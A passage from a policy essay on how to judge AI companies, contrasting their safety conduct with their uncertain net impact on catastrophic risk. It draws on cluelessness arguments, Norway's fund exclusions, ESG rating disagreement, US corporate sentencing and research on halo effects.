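OpenAI sped up progress through the same channels more than any other company, at least if Hao is right about how slowly Google moved. OpenAI worried in its charter about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025), but ChatGPT did more than any other product to start a race.

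ChatGPT also alerted the public. Alexander thinks a global pause has looked more achievable since about 2023, when ordinary people began to grasp what ChatGPT implied. If governments eventually slow AI down, an assessor would have to give OpenAI some of the credit. OpenAI's recent disclosure of pretraining loss, which Zarkesh calls "a true olive branch", is another possible benefit.

An assessment of OpenAI's effect on the world should include the talent it brought together. Anthropic's founders met or worked together there, so without OpenAI there would probably be no Anthropic. An assessor therefore has to decide whether Anthropic helps or hurts before judging OpenAI's overall effect.

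Unusually good evidence supports the "rivals hire the same people" baseline for OpenAI in November 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that month, Microsoft offered within days to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Had OpenAI collapsed that week, much of the team would have carried on at Microsoft. But the offer doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had founded OpenAI in 2015.

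Publishing its model weights would count both for and against DeepSeek, because it lets outside researchers study the models and criminals remove the safeguards. The company's release of R1 in January 2025 also intensified the AI race, and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

The effect of a company that releases open weights depends heavily on whether we compare it with a world where the company never existed or one where it closes tomorrow. Nobody would have R1 if DeepSeek had never existed, but everyone who downloaded R1 will still have it if DeepSeek closes tomorrow. Closing would therefore prevent only the effects of future models, which may be small because Alibaba and others publish models of similar ability that people would use instead. So DeepSeek could have done considerable harm in the past and still make little difference by continuing. It could also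 have done little harm so far but make a large difference by continuing, if a future release goes much further than its competitors would.

### When even the sign is unknown

Better data would narrow some of these estimates, but some philosophers think more data would not be enough. In a 2000 article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even trivial acts can change who meets whom, and so who is born, for the rest of history. Lenman concluded that we have almost no idea which of our acts have the best consequences overall, and he considered this a serious objection to consequentialism.

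The usual reply is that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant from sparing the woman than from killing her. In her 2016 article *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves accepts this reply when the unknown effects are symmetrical. She is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and no clear way to weigh them. Giving to a malaria charity, for example, saves lives but may also change the size of the population, which could be good or bad for decades.

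AI companies are a clear case of complex cluelessness. Christiano's argument about hardware is a reason to think that speed lowers the risk, while the shortage of time for safety research is a reason to think that speed raises it. Having a reason on each side doesn't mean that the two cancel out.

Greaves considers representing this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Let *p* again be the chance that Dogwood would take Birch's place. Birch changes the risk by 20 − (15 + 8*p*) = 5 − 8*p* points. If the evidence allows any value of *p* from 40% to 80%, it doesn't show whether Birch raises or lowers the risk. The effect could be anything from an increase of 1.8 points to a decrease of 1.4.

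Birch's directors have to decide whether to continue, and their salaries give them a reason to guess in Birch's favour. If they choose 60%, Birch raises the risk by 0.2 points and should close, but if they choose 65%, it lowers the risk by the same amount and should continue. The evidence doesn't favour either figure, so the reply that they should act on their best guess doesn't remove this pressure. Zarkesh describes the same pressure at Anthropic, where the more charitably people viewed OpenAI, the harder it became to justify their own company's speed on safety grounds.

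Another reply is that AI is an easier case than the bandit's. Most of what matters in the long run may depend on whether a catastrophe happens in the next few decades, so an assessor doesn't have to trace anybody's descendants for two thousand years. This removes much of Lenman's problem, but complex cluelessness remains because people disagree about the chance of that catastrophe.

A more practical reply is that *p* can be estimated partly from evidence. When a company pauses training or loses a team, outsiders can watch where the customers and researchers go and whether competitors speed up. Enough cases like Microsoft's offer could narrow the range for *p* until it lies entirely above or below 62.5%. That would settle whether Birch's result is positive or negative if the other figures were right, but those are uncertain too. Carlsmith's judgement that Anthropic is good in expectation and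 Zarkesh's doubt both seem reasonable as guesses.

Cluelessness is less of a problem when rating a company's conduct. To judge whether a company should test its models for help with bioweapons, a reviewer can compare the company with the same company without the test. Rivals, investors and laws are much the same in both cases, so the comparison involves far fewer unknowns. There are exceptions, such as Juniper, whose good record led legislators to shelve a safety law. But a reviewer can usually be more confident that a test helps than that the company's existence does.

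If nobody can tell whether a company's existence helps or hurts, conduct may be all that outsiders can rate, but that doesn't show that conduct matters most. Attendance isn't the point of a school, even though a school can measure it precisely and can't know how its pupils' lives would have gone elsewhere. An unknown effect may still be enormous. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the range for Birch runs from 144 million extra expected deaths to 112 million fewer. If Birch's excellent testing removes half a percentage point of risk, it prevents 40 million expected deaths. A conduct rating would rightly give Birch credit for the tests but leave out an effect that could be more than three times as large in the other direction.

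## How do investors and courts separate a company's conduct from its effects?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the net impact of Philip Morris or Boeing either. Investors still have to decide whether to own their shares, and judges have to decide how much a company should pay when it breaks the law. Some of the rules investors and judges use are more than thirty years old, so critics have had much longer to find weaknesses in them than in AI ratings.

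### What Norway refuses to own

Norway puts its oil revenue into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests in more than 7,000 companies. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines* gives the fund two duties: to create lasting value for present and future Norwegians, and to avoid companies that cause or contribute to serious violations of ethical norms. For the second duty, an independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude. Norges Bank, the central bank that runs the fund, usually made the final decision.

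The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) separates what a company makes from how it behaves. The examples come from the exclusion list of Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund.

| | What the company makes | How the company behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Tobacco, recreational cannabis, and weapons that violate humanitarian principles in normal use, such as nuclear weapons and cluster munitions | An unacceptable risk that the company contributes to or is responsible for serious wrongs, such as human rights violations, severe environmental damage or gross corruption |
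| Must the fund exclude the company? | Yes | No, the bank can choose another response |
| Does it help the company to be careful? | No | Yes |
| Example | Philip Morris International, excluded in January 2010 for tobacco | ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, excluded in January 2016 for gross corruption |

Philip Morris International could treat its tobacco growers perfectly and still stay on the fund's exclusion list. The company would have to give up tobacco altogether to come off it, because the fund may exclude a company no matter how small a share of its business tobacco is, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2021*. Coal is an intermediate case because the fund may exclude a mining or power company that gets 30% or more of its income from coal burned for energy, but the bank must also consider the company's plans to change.

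ZTE has more ways to reverse its exclusion. When deciding whether to exclude a company for its conduct, the bank can consider how likely further violations are, whether the company is doing what could be expected to prevent them, and whether it is helping the people it has hurt. These questions are mostly about what the company will do next, so the conduct test comes close to judging character. The Council on Ethics' *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025* reports that companies do not necessarily follow their written strategies. The Council therefore started asking for whistleblowing reports, action plans and evidence that companies had carried them out. Most raters of AI companies cannot get that much information.

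Neither test measures net impact. The fund does not weigh a cigarette maker's jobs and taxes against the deaths its cigarettes cause, or ask whether a competitor would have sold the same cigarettes. But applying the conduct test still involves judging some effects. Often a company has only supplied something to a government or business partner that did the actual wrong. The Council then asks how important the product was in making the wrong possible, and whether the company adapted it specially for a conflict. A reviewer can hardly judge the product's importance without some idea of what would have happened if the company had refused to sell it.

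### When the verdict costs too much

On 4 November 2025 Norway's parliament asked the government to review these rules, and three days later the government suspended the main part of them. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), the Council can still identify companies that violate the criteria but can no longer recommend excluding them. The bank is supposed to talk to those companies, vote at their meetings and perhaps sell their shares under its ordinary powers, without making new decisions on exclusion. Its list nevertheless shows five exclusions dated 26 February 2026, with no explanation of how they fit the suspension.

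The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said it had become harder to tell what counts as contributing to a serious violation, and the committee's mandate noted that the line between military and civilian technology had blurred. GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles* gives a more specific reason. Parliament worried that the Council might call for excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft because they provided services to the Israeli government. The fund held $103 billion of their shares, roughly 5% of its total holdings of about $1.9 trillion.

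If GlobalCapital is right, Norway's conduct test worked well until the fund faced having to condemn companies it could not easily do without. Other big funds could face the same problem, because all three companies are among the largest investors in AI, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. A nonprofit that grades AI companies has less reason to avoid a harsh judgment, because it can give Google an F without losing 5% of its savings.

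The committee that reviewed the rules delivered its report on 15 October 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) describes the committee's proposal that the Council keep assessing the risk of serious violations but leave the choice of response to the bank, which would normally try to influence a company before excluding it. Financial considerations could sometimes outweigh ethical ones, according to Tveitdal's *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (2026).

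A good argument for dividing the work this way is that the Council would be under pressure to find Alphabet innocent if it had to exclude every large company it found guilty. Under the proposal, the Council could say that Alphabet poses an unacceptable ethical risk, and the bank could say that it was keeping the shares anyway. But this honesty would do little good if the public never saw the Council's findings, and under the temporary rules its risk assessments are secret. The committee wants the fund to keep publishing its exclusions and the reasons for them, but that would not tell the public about a company that the Council condemned and the bank kept.

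### Nuclear weapons for an ally

The committee's most controversial proposal would change the list of products. The fund would still refuse to own makers of nuclear weapons, except those based in countries that are allied with Norway and recognised as nuclear-weapon states by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which in practice means the United States, Britain and France. The committee explained in a press release, quoted in FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026), that NATO's nuclear umbrella has become more important and that these companies make weapons Norway needs for its own protection.

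The committee's chair, Svein Gjedrem, said the committee believes "it is ethical to produce nuclear weapons" within the limits of the treaty, according to *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*, a report from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that Norway relies on NATO's deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies behind it. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reports that a Green politician called the proposal "completely crazy" and that some members of Stoltenberg's own Labour Party also objected. The list of banned products has not changed yet, because the government will consult the public before it makes a proposal.

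Under the old rule, it didn't matter who would own the weapon. The fund excluded Lockheed Martin, an American company, in 2013 and Larsen & Toubro, an Indian one, in 2024, both for producing nuclear weapons. India has never signed the treaty, so under the new rule the fund could readmit Lockheed Martin but not Larsen & Toubro. Suppose the two made identical parts, guarded their plans equally well and never had an accident. Their products and conduct would be the same, but the fund would still treat them differently because of whom the weapons protect. That is a judgement about effects, specifically effects on Norway. An Indian fund could use the same reasoning to keep Larsen & Toubro and exclude its foreign rivals.

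The proposal still isn't absurd. The old rule bans weapons that violate humanitarian principles "through their normal use", and people disagree about what the normal use of a nuclear weapon is. If the normal use is to explode over a city, that is equally terrible whoever fires the weapon, so the weapon can be judged without asking who owns it. ICAN (2026) took a similar view in its submission to the committee, calling weapons of mass destruction fundamentally incompatible with responsible investment. But if the normal use is to sit in a submarine and discourage an attack, whether the weapon does good depends on who owns it and whom they want to deter. The committee evidently thinks of nuclear weapons mainly as deterrents.

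Even someone who agrees could object to the test the committee chose, because a company's home country is only a rough guide to who will use its products. Airbus, for example, is registered in the Netherlands, which has no nuclear weapons of its own, but the fund has excluded it since 2006 for its part in producing them. Tveitdal summarises the proposal as letting in companies that produce nuclear weapons for the United States, Britain and France, which would seem to include Airbus. Under the press release's wording, whether Airbus qualifies might depend on which country counts as its home. The Church of Norway asked the committee to give more weight to what companies make and do than to where they are based.

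The church also wanted to add lethal autonomous weapons controlled by AI to the list of products. It cited the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza. An autonomous weapon could fit a product test fairly well because it has one purpose, but a general AI model fits badly because it can write a school timetable or help plan an air strike. If a fund applied the committee's reasoning to general models, it could accept an American developer that sold its model to the Pentagon and reject a Chinese developer that sold an equally capable one to the Chinese army. That might be a reasonable view about which army should have better AI, but it wouldn't be evidence of which developer was more careful.

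### How a tobacco company gets 84 out of 100

Many investors have no ethics council and rely on commercial ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. In 2023 S&P Global gave the electric car maker Tesla an ESG score of 37 out of 100 and gave 84 to Philip Morris International, which Norway had refused to own for thirteen years.

This was not necessarily a mistake. Such a rating covers dozens of subjects, including factory emissions, child labour on farms, bribery and board independence, and a cigarette maker can do well on nearly all of them. Suppose a rater weights ten subjects equally, and the company gets 90 on nine of them and zero for the harm its product does. Its score is (9 × 90 + 0)/10 = 81. If the rater leaves out the harm of the product, the score is 90. It could also be 90 if the rater includes that harm but compares the company only with other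 cigarette makers, since they all sell something deadly.

Raters have a reason to compare companies within an industry. An investor who has already decided to own tobacco shares wants to know which company is least likely to have children working in its fields. But comparing scores across industries can't show that Philip Morris does more good than Tesla, because each score rates a company against others in its industry. It is a role-relative judgement, like praise for the careful cigarette maker described earlier.

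Some ESG ratings, including those from MSCI, one of the largest raters, are meant to measure how well a company manages environmental and social risks to its own finances, not how well it treats the world. Under that approach, a million smokers' deaths would hardly affect a tobacco company's rating unless they led to lawsuits or new taxes. A similar rating of AI companies might give more weight to a lawsuit over copyrighted books than to a small chance of human extinction, because nobody could sue the company after extinction.

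### Why the raters disagree

If ESG ratings measured conduct well, different raters should mostly agree. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by the economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared the ratings of six large agencies. The correlations between agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, on a scale where 0 means two agencies' scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between the two best-known agencies' credit ratings, which estimate whether a company will repay its debts, is above 0.9.

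Credit raters can check their predictions against whether companies repay their debts, but ESG raters have no comparable way to check whether a company had good labour practices. On governance, the part of the rating nearest to a company's character, the average correlation between ESG raters' scores was only 0.30.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from.

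| Source of disagreement | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Two agencies assess the same subject with different indicators, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits |
| Scope | 38% | One agency covers a subject, such as lobbying, that another ignores |
| Weight | 6% | Two agencies attach different importance to the same subject |

Weight's small share is surprising because arguments about ratings are often about what matters most. But it fits the earlier calculation, in which the top three companies stayed in the same order when existential safety counted for half of the AI Safety Index. Differences in measurement are harder to resolve because each indicator can capture something real. If one agency looked only at Meta's whistleblowing policy and another looked only at how Meta treated Sarah Wynn-Williams, they would disagree while both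 claiming to measure the same thing.

The study also found that an agency that rates a company highly on one subject tends to rate it highly on others, possibly because analysts let their overall impression of the company influence each rating. Anyone who grades Anthropic or xAI could easily do the same, and a reader may then mistake good marks in six domains for six separate pieces of evidence.

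It may still be possible to judge conduct, but a single score for "responsibility" depends heavily on who produced it. This suggests that investors should ask which practices a rating covers and how the rater measured them.

### A fine in two parts

American courts have to combine a company's conduct and its effects into a single fine. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organisations, which took effect in 1991 and are now advisory, the court first calculates a base fine that depends mainly on the offence and its effects. It then multiplies that fine by a number that depends mainly on the company's conduct.

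Suppose an AI company falsifies its safety tests, and customers who relied on them lose $20 million. The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table based on the offence's seriousness, the money the company gained, and the money others lost. The customers' loss counts only to the extent that the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

The court then calculates a culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. It gains up to 5 more if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, with the largest increases for larger organisations, and 3 more if it obstructed justice. It loses 3 points if it had an effective compliance and ethics programme, and 5 if it promptly reported the crime itself, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility.

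| Culpability score | Lowest and highest multiplier | Fine on a base of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 2.0 to 4.0 | $40 million to $80 million |
| 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $20 million to $40 million |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $8 million to $16 million |
| 0 or less | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1 million to $4 million |

With a score of 5, the company pays a fine of between $20 million and $40 million. If the court credits its compliance programme, the score falls to 2 and the fine falls to between $8 million and $16 million. The customers lost the same amount in both cases. The programme failed to stop this crime, but under the guidelines one failure does not necessarily mean a programme is ineffective. So a judge can decide that a company was generally careful even though something bad happened, and a fair critic should be able to do the same.

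Luck still affects the size of the fine. If the customers had happened to lose only $2 million, and that had still been the largest of the three amounts, a company with the same score would have paid a tenth as much. Someone who thinks luck should not affect blame will dislike this. A defender could say that the fine also keeps companies from profiting from crime, so it isn't purely a measure of blame. The guidelines deal with compensation separately, through restitution to the victims, and a good compliance programme does not reduce what the company owes them.

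Because harm and conduct are multiplied rather than averaged, good conduct can shrink a fine by 80% or more but never to zero, and it saves more money when the harm is greater. Taking three points off the score saves this company $12 million to $24 million, but it would save only a tenth of that if the base were $2 million.

The court does not need to estimate the company's net impact. It doesn't reduce the fine because the company's other products cured people, or because a competitor would have deceived the same customers. For price-fixing, the court doesn't even estimate how much customers overpaid, since that would require knowing what prices would have been if the companies had competed. Under the guidelines, it uses 20% of the affected sales instead. The guidelines also set a minimum multiplier of 0.75 for this crime, so a score of 2 on a $20 million base gives a fine of between $15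 million and $16 million. The compliance programme saves the company much less here, perhaps because price-fixing is so profitable.

If a court finds that an organisation operated mainly for a criminal purpose or by criminal means, it ignores the culpability score and sets the fine high enough to take everything the organisation owns, as far as the law allows. Good conduct in other respects, such as careful bookkeeping, doesn't reduce the fine. Critics who think nobody should be building superintelligence want something similar for AI companies, but the rule applies to crimes, and building a frontier model is legal.

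Courts very rarely grant the discount for a good compliance programme. The US Sentencing Commission's 2022 review of the guidelines' first thirty years found that only 11 of 4,946 sentenced organisations had received it. Most of the sentenced organisations were small and had no programme, and a company normally loses the discount if its senior executives took part in the crime. Large companies with good programmes often stay out of court by reaching an agreement with prosecutors. The figure therefore does not show that compliance programmes are nearly always bad, but it does mean that judges have had little practice at telling a careful company from one whose programme is good only on paper.

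### Reforming a company instead of fining it

In *Clockwork Corporations* (2018), Mihailis Diamantis argues that fines are a poor way to punish companies. A company can't suffer, and those who pay are mostly shareholders, while the executives who caused the trouble may have left years ago with their bonuses. Diamantis thinks a company remains the same offender while it keeps the flaw that led to its crime. He proposes that courts spend less effort on the size of the fine and more on finding which policies, procedures or habits produced the crime and forcing the company to change them.

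The title alludes to *A Clockwork Orange*, Anthony Burgess's novel in which the state conditions a violent young man until he becomes incapable of violence. Most readers are horrified because the treatment destroys his freedom to choose. Diamantis thinks this objection does not apply to companies because they have no dignity to violate, so a court may impose a kind of treatment on Dogwood that it must never impose on a person.

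If Dogwood had hidden a failed safety test, a judge could order it to let its safety team stop a launch and send test results straight to the board, and an outside monitor could check for three years that it complied. The guidelines already allow judges to put a company on probation and require a compliance programme. Diamantis would make this kind of reform the main point of the punishment. The judge would have to understand how Dogwood works, but would not need to know whether it makes the world better off.

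The philosopher and legal scholar John Hasnas has argued that no accepted purpose of punishment justifies punishing a company as distinct from the guilty people inside it, because the burden always falls on shareholders, employees and customers who did nothing wrong. Forced reform still burdens them to some extent, since monitors are expensive and delayed launches eliminate jobs. Diamantis's answer is that reform hurts innocent people much less than a large fine does, and that it gives them something in return, since shareholders end up owning a company that is less likely to break the law again. That seems a good answer to the objection about harming innocent people. It is less clear why reform should count as punishment, when a regulator could order the same changes without a criminal trial. One reason might be that a court uses a conviction to tell the public that the company did wrong,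 which matters only if a company is capable of wrongdoing and not just of malfunctioning.

Matthew Caulfield and William Laufer complain that lawyers and business ethicists treat companies as moral agents when it is convenient, without having justified it. If a company has no character, a court that orders "character reform" is just regulating it under a grander name. Diamantis can reply that by character he means only the policies, procedures and culture that lead a company to behave as it does, and that a court can change those whether or not the company is a moral agent. This reply saves his proposal, but it takes away some of the moral force of the word "character".

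Laufer had raised a more practical worry in 1999, that if courts reward compliance programmes, companies will spend just enough on compliance to protect themselves. Senior managers may then take less care because they can blame any crime on a disobedient employee. A company under a reform order has the same temptation. Dogwood could create the safety team and hold every meeting the judge asked for, while letting staff know that voting to stop a launch would hurt their chances of promotion.

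Court supervision helps with this, because a monitor who stays for years can see whether the safety team ever wins an argument. But the monitor can be sure that Dogwood has changed only if the company is again tempted to hide a failed test, and that may not happen within three years.

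## How should the two judgements be used together?

A legislator who wants to ban what Dogwood does has to ask whether the world would be better off without such companies, but a judge who orders it to reform does not. Which judgement people need depends on the options they have, so two people can want different judgements of the same company without disagreeing.

| Who is deciding | What they are choosing | What they most need to know |
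|---|---|---|
| Customer | Which existing product to buy | Safety conduct |
| Job seeker | Whether to take a particular job | The effect of that job, and the company's character |
| Regulator | Which companies to inspect first | Safety conduct, and how dangerous the models are |
| Investor or donor | Whether to give a company more money | What the extra money would do |
| Rival company | Which practices to copy | The effect of each practice |
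| Legislator weighing a moratorium | Whether anyone may build such models | The effect of the whole industry |

### A hospital and a legislator

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarise patients' records and has narrowed the choice to Alder's and Cedar's. Both companies will exist whichever it picks. The hospital needs to know which company looks for dangerous errors, protects data and admits its mistakes, and a good conduct rating covers much of that. An estimate of Alder's net impact would help far less, partly because nobody has a reliable one and partly because the hospital's money goes to an AI developer either way.

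This doesn't mean that one customer's money is too small to matter, which is the excuse Glover's bandits used. The hospital has to think about effects on the world again if it is deciding whether to use AI at all, or whether to join a boycott big enough to shrink the industry.

Legislators do face that larger choice. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A pause would stop both Alder and Cedar, so the difference in their conduct gives legislators little reason to vote either way.

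Even an accurate impact assessment of each company could mislead the legislator. In the earlier example of Birch and Dogwood, the risk of catastrophe was 20% if both continued, 22% if only Birch stopped and 5% if both stopped. Birch's presence lowers the risk by two points, so an assessor would favour keeping it. Yet a law that stopped both companies would lower the risk by 15 points. The legislator has to compare the world with the industry to the world without it, and allow for foreign developers the law might not reach.

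A company's conduct matters more once a pause ends. Under the bill, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, and officials would have to decide whose test results to believe.

### Jobs, money and copying

Joe Carlsmith's view is that a company's net impact need not decide whether someone should work there. This is most convincing when applied to people whose work differs from the company's main business. For an engineer who makes models more capable, net impact is close to the main question. A safety researcher can put more weight on the company's character, because the research does little good if the company ignores it.

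Carlsmith also worries that when safety-minded people join an AI company, outsiders will take this as a stronger endorsement than it is and trust the company too much. He wrote his post partly to clarify how far his own endorsement goes. A job seeker can also prepare for a change of mind. The Anthropic employee who wrote down possible reasons to quit included one for each judgement: deciding that the company was bad for the world on balance, and a severe or wilful violation of its safety policy.

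Buying Anthropic shares from another shareholder gives the company no new money, but buying newly issued shares pays for chips and staff, so the buyer should ask what those will do. The effect of the new spending can differ from the company's net impact so far. The next billion dollars might go to security even at a company that has done harm, or to catching up with a rival at one that has done good. Donors face the same question when a company or its staff ask them to fund a project.

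A regulator with few inspectors shouldn't choose which companies to inspect first by conduct rating alone. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index, but a careless company with weak models can be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with the strongest models.

A rival company hardly needs an overall verdict. Dogwood can copy Birch's tests without deciding what it thinks of Birch. Marks for each practice, like those SaferAI gave to companies' safety frameworks, would be more useful to Dogwood than a single grade. If it relied on a single grade, it might copy the leader's mistakes too.

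### Birch under three rules

Suppose a rater gives Birch 3.3 out of 4 for safety conduct, a B+. The evidence on its net impact is as poor as before, so Birch might raise the risk of catastrophe by up to 1.8 percentage points or lower it by up to 1.4. The rater can publish the two verdicts separately, require a minimum score on one before counting the other, or combine them into one score.

To merge the two judgements, the rater has to put net impact on the same four-point scale as character. One way is to give 2 points for no effect, add a point for each percentage point of risk the company removes, and subtract a point for each one it adds. Birch then gets between 0.2 and 3.4 for impact, and the rater averages that with its character score of 3.3.

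| Rule | If Birch adds 1.8 points of risk | If Birch removes 1.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts | B+ for conduct, harmful overall | B+ for conduct, helpful overall |
| Minimum: the company must not raise the risk | Fails, whatever its conduct | Passes, with a B+ |
| One score, equal weights | 1.75 (C-) | 3.35 (B+) |

The merged score is the hardest to defend, though it looks the most precise. One point of conduct offsets one percentage point of risk, which is 80 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill everyone. No rater would openly claim that a better whistleblowing policy and some bug bounties make up for that many deaths. The score also counts Birch's tests twice, once as good conduct and once for the harm they prevent. If Birch got 3.3 for conduct and 1.2 for impact while Cedar got 1.0 and 3.5, both would average 2.25, which would help neither the hospital nor the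 legislator. American courts can multiply harm by culpability because they can usually put a figure on the harm first.

A minimum suits someone who has to say yes or no, such as an official who issues licences. Norway's fund used one for tobacco, so a cigarette maker couldn't get back in through good conduct. But the evidence doesn't show which column of the table Birch belongs in, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Birch fails if it must show that it probably doesn't raise the risk, but passes if its critics must show that it does.

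The rater could instead set the minimum on conduct, and assess net impact only for companies that get at least a C (2.0). Assessors would then not have to work out whether a reckless company does good. But tiny differences would matter a lot, since Google DeepMind's 2.01 in the AI Safety Index would pass by a hundredth of a point.

A rating that anybody might read is best given as two separate verdicts. Readers can use the one that fits their decision, and they can see when a verdict is "we don't know", which an average would hide. The drawback is that a newspaper may print one verdict, such as a B+, and leave out the other.

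### Feeding the hostages

Critics who think nobody should be building superintelligence can object to publishing the B+ at all. If Birch ought to stop, a good grade for working carefully may help it continue by making it easier to recruit staff, raise money and calm legislators. By grading how Birch conducts its business, the rater also seems to accept that the business should exist.

The differences between kidnappers would still matter a great deal to the hostages. If raters refused to distinguish Alder from Cedar, both companies would carry on, and careful testing would lose one of its few rewards. Current grades aren't flattering either. But the objection can hold even if the grade is right because, as Sidgwick saw, praising a good quality can do harm.

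So the objection is weak if readers conclude from a grade only that Birch tests its models well, but strong if they go on to infer that Birch's existence does good.

Psychologists call this a halo effect. Chernev and Blair (2015), in *Doing Well by Doing Good*, gave 56 people at an executive seminar the same red wine and told half of them that the winery gave 10% of its sales revenue to the American Heart Association. Those people rated the taste at 5.07 out of 9 on average, against 4.36 for the rest. The donation raised ratings only among people who knew little about wine.

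In another experiment, 194 people recruited online judged a teeth-whitening product from before-and-after pictures. When the information came from an independent news organisation, people who read that the company gave to UNICEF rated the product 4.06 out of 7, against 3.32 for people who read nothing about donations. When it came from the company's own advertisement, mentioning the donations didn't help (3.36 against 3.73). In a test with a hair-loss treatment, the effect also disappeared when the experimenters had first got people thinking about companies that donate for publicity.

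This is rather awkward for raters of AI companies, because an independent grade comes from the kind of source that produced a halo, and most readers know as little about AI safety as the novices knew about wine. *Consumer Perceptions of Corporate Social Responsibility* is more directly relevant to ratings. In its two studies, people who knew about one responsible practice, such as recycling, assumed that the company also behaved well in areas they knew little about, including its treatment of the local community.

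Still, nobody in these experiments judged whether a company should exist. The wine study was also small, and a gift to charity is unrelated to how a wine tastes, whereas testing is closely related to whether a model is safe. Chernev and Blair suspect that the effect might reverse when the good deed is part of the company's main work, because customers may think it made the product worse. For example, a buyer might take a high safety grade to mean that the model is too cautious. A rater could settle some of this with an inexpensive survey that shows one group Birch's grade alone, shows another the grade with a warning about what it leaves out, and asks both whether Birch should continue.

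### Do bad grades improve companies?

The case for publishing grades anyway is that they might change how companies behave. The Future of Life Institute hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

Research on pollution offers decent evidence for this. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred firms after an agency that rates companies for socially responsible investors widened its coverage, and compared newly rated firms with unrated ones. Firms with poor environmental ratings later improved more than the others. Chatterji and Toffel had expected the strongest response from firms that had cheap ways to improve or more to gain from improving. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* also reports that poorly rated firms tended to cut toxic emissions more than firms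 with good ratings or none. In highly regulated industries, even unrated firms cleaned up when agencies rated their peers.

Good grades may make companies behave worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research on some of the first ESG ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that firms let their performance slip after getting favourable ratings. If AI companies react the same way, ratings would improve behaviour most at Mistral and xAI and least at Anthropic, which is also the company most likely to benefit from a halo effect.

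Nobody has shown anything comparable for AI companies. The nearest thing is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that some set up internal processes to do so. That is real influence, but only on disclosure, and much of it didn't last. The averages are also hard to compare. The researchers changed how they gathered information in 2024, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that they later made several indicators harder to satisfy.

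Some of the changes look like the pollution results. AI21 Labs, well below average in 2023, rose from 25 points to 66 by 2025. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. However, companies with extreme scores often drift towards the average even without pressure from a rating. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for an excellent one.

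The AI Safety Index is even less conclusive. Of the seven companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in summer 2025, six had a higher score a year later. The rises ranged from 0.02 for Anthropic to 0.26 for Meta and Z.ai, while xAI lost 0.58. But between winter 2025 and summer 2026, four of eight letter grades fell and only Meta's rose. Meanwhile, the institute added two indicators and a reviewer, and new safety laws arrived in California and elsewhere. Max Tegmark told Axios that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and noted that more than half of the companies now answer it. He is hardly neutral, but companies would have little reason to answer if they didn't care about their grades.

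American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so pollution researchers could check whether a firm had become cleaner or had just learned to please the rating agency. Outsiders who want to check an AI company's grade have little besides the documents it was based on.

### What Birch's rater should print

A rater can't control what readers infer, but can make the wrong inference harder to draw. Birch's B+ might come with the following notes, printed on the same page and in the same type size as the grade.

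| The rater should state | For Birch |
|---|---|
| Scope | Testing, security, governance and reporting at Birch, from January to June. Most of the evidence is public. |
| Excluded questions | This grade does not cover whether Birch should exist, or whether the world is better or worse with it. |
| Standard | The same written standard for every company. All of them could get an A, and all of them could fail. |
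| What would change the grade | C if Birch releases a model that failed its tests. A- if an outside auditor confirms its security. |

The scope should specify which company or division the grade covers and who is supposed to act on the grade, because a customer and a legislator would need different evidence. Wang and colleagues note that scorecards of AI companies use similar methods but are based on different ideas about how the results will lead to improvements.

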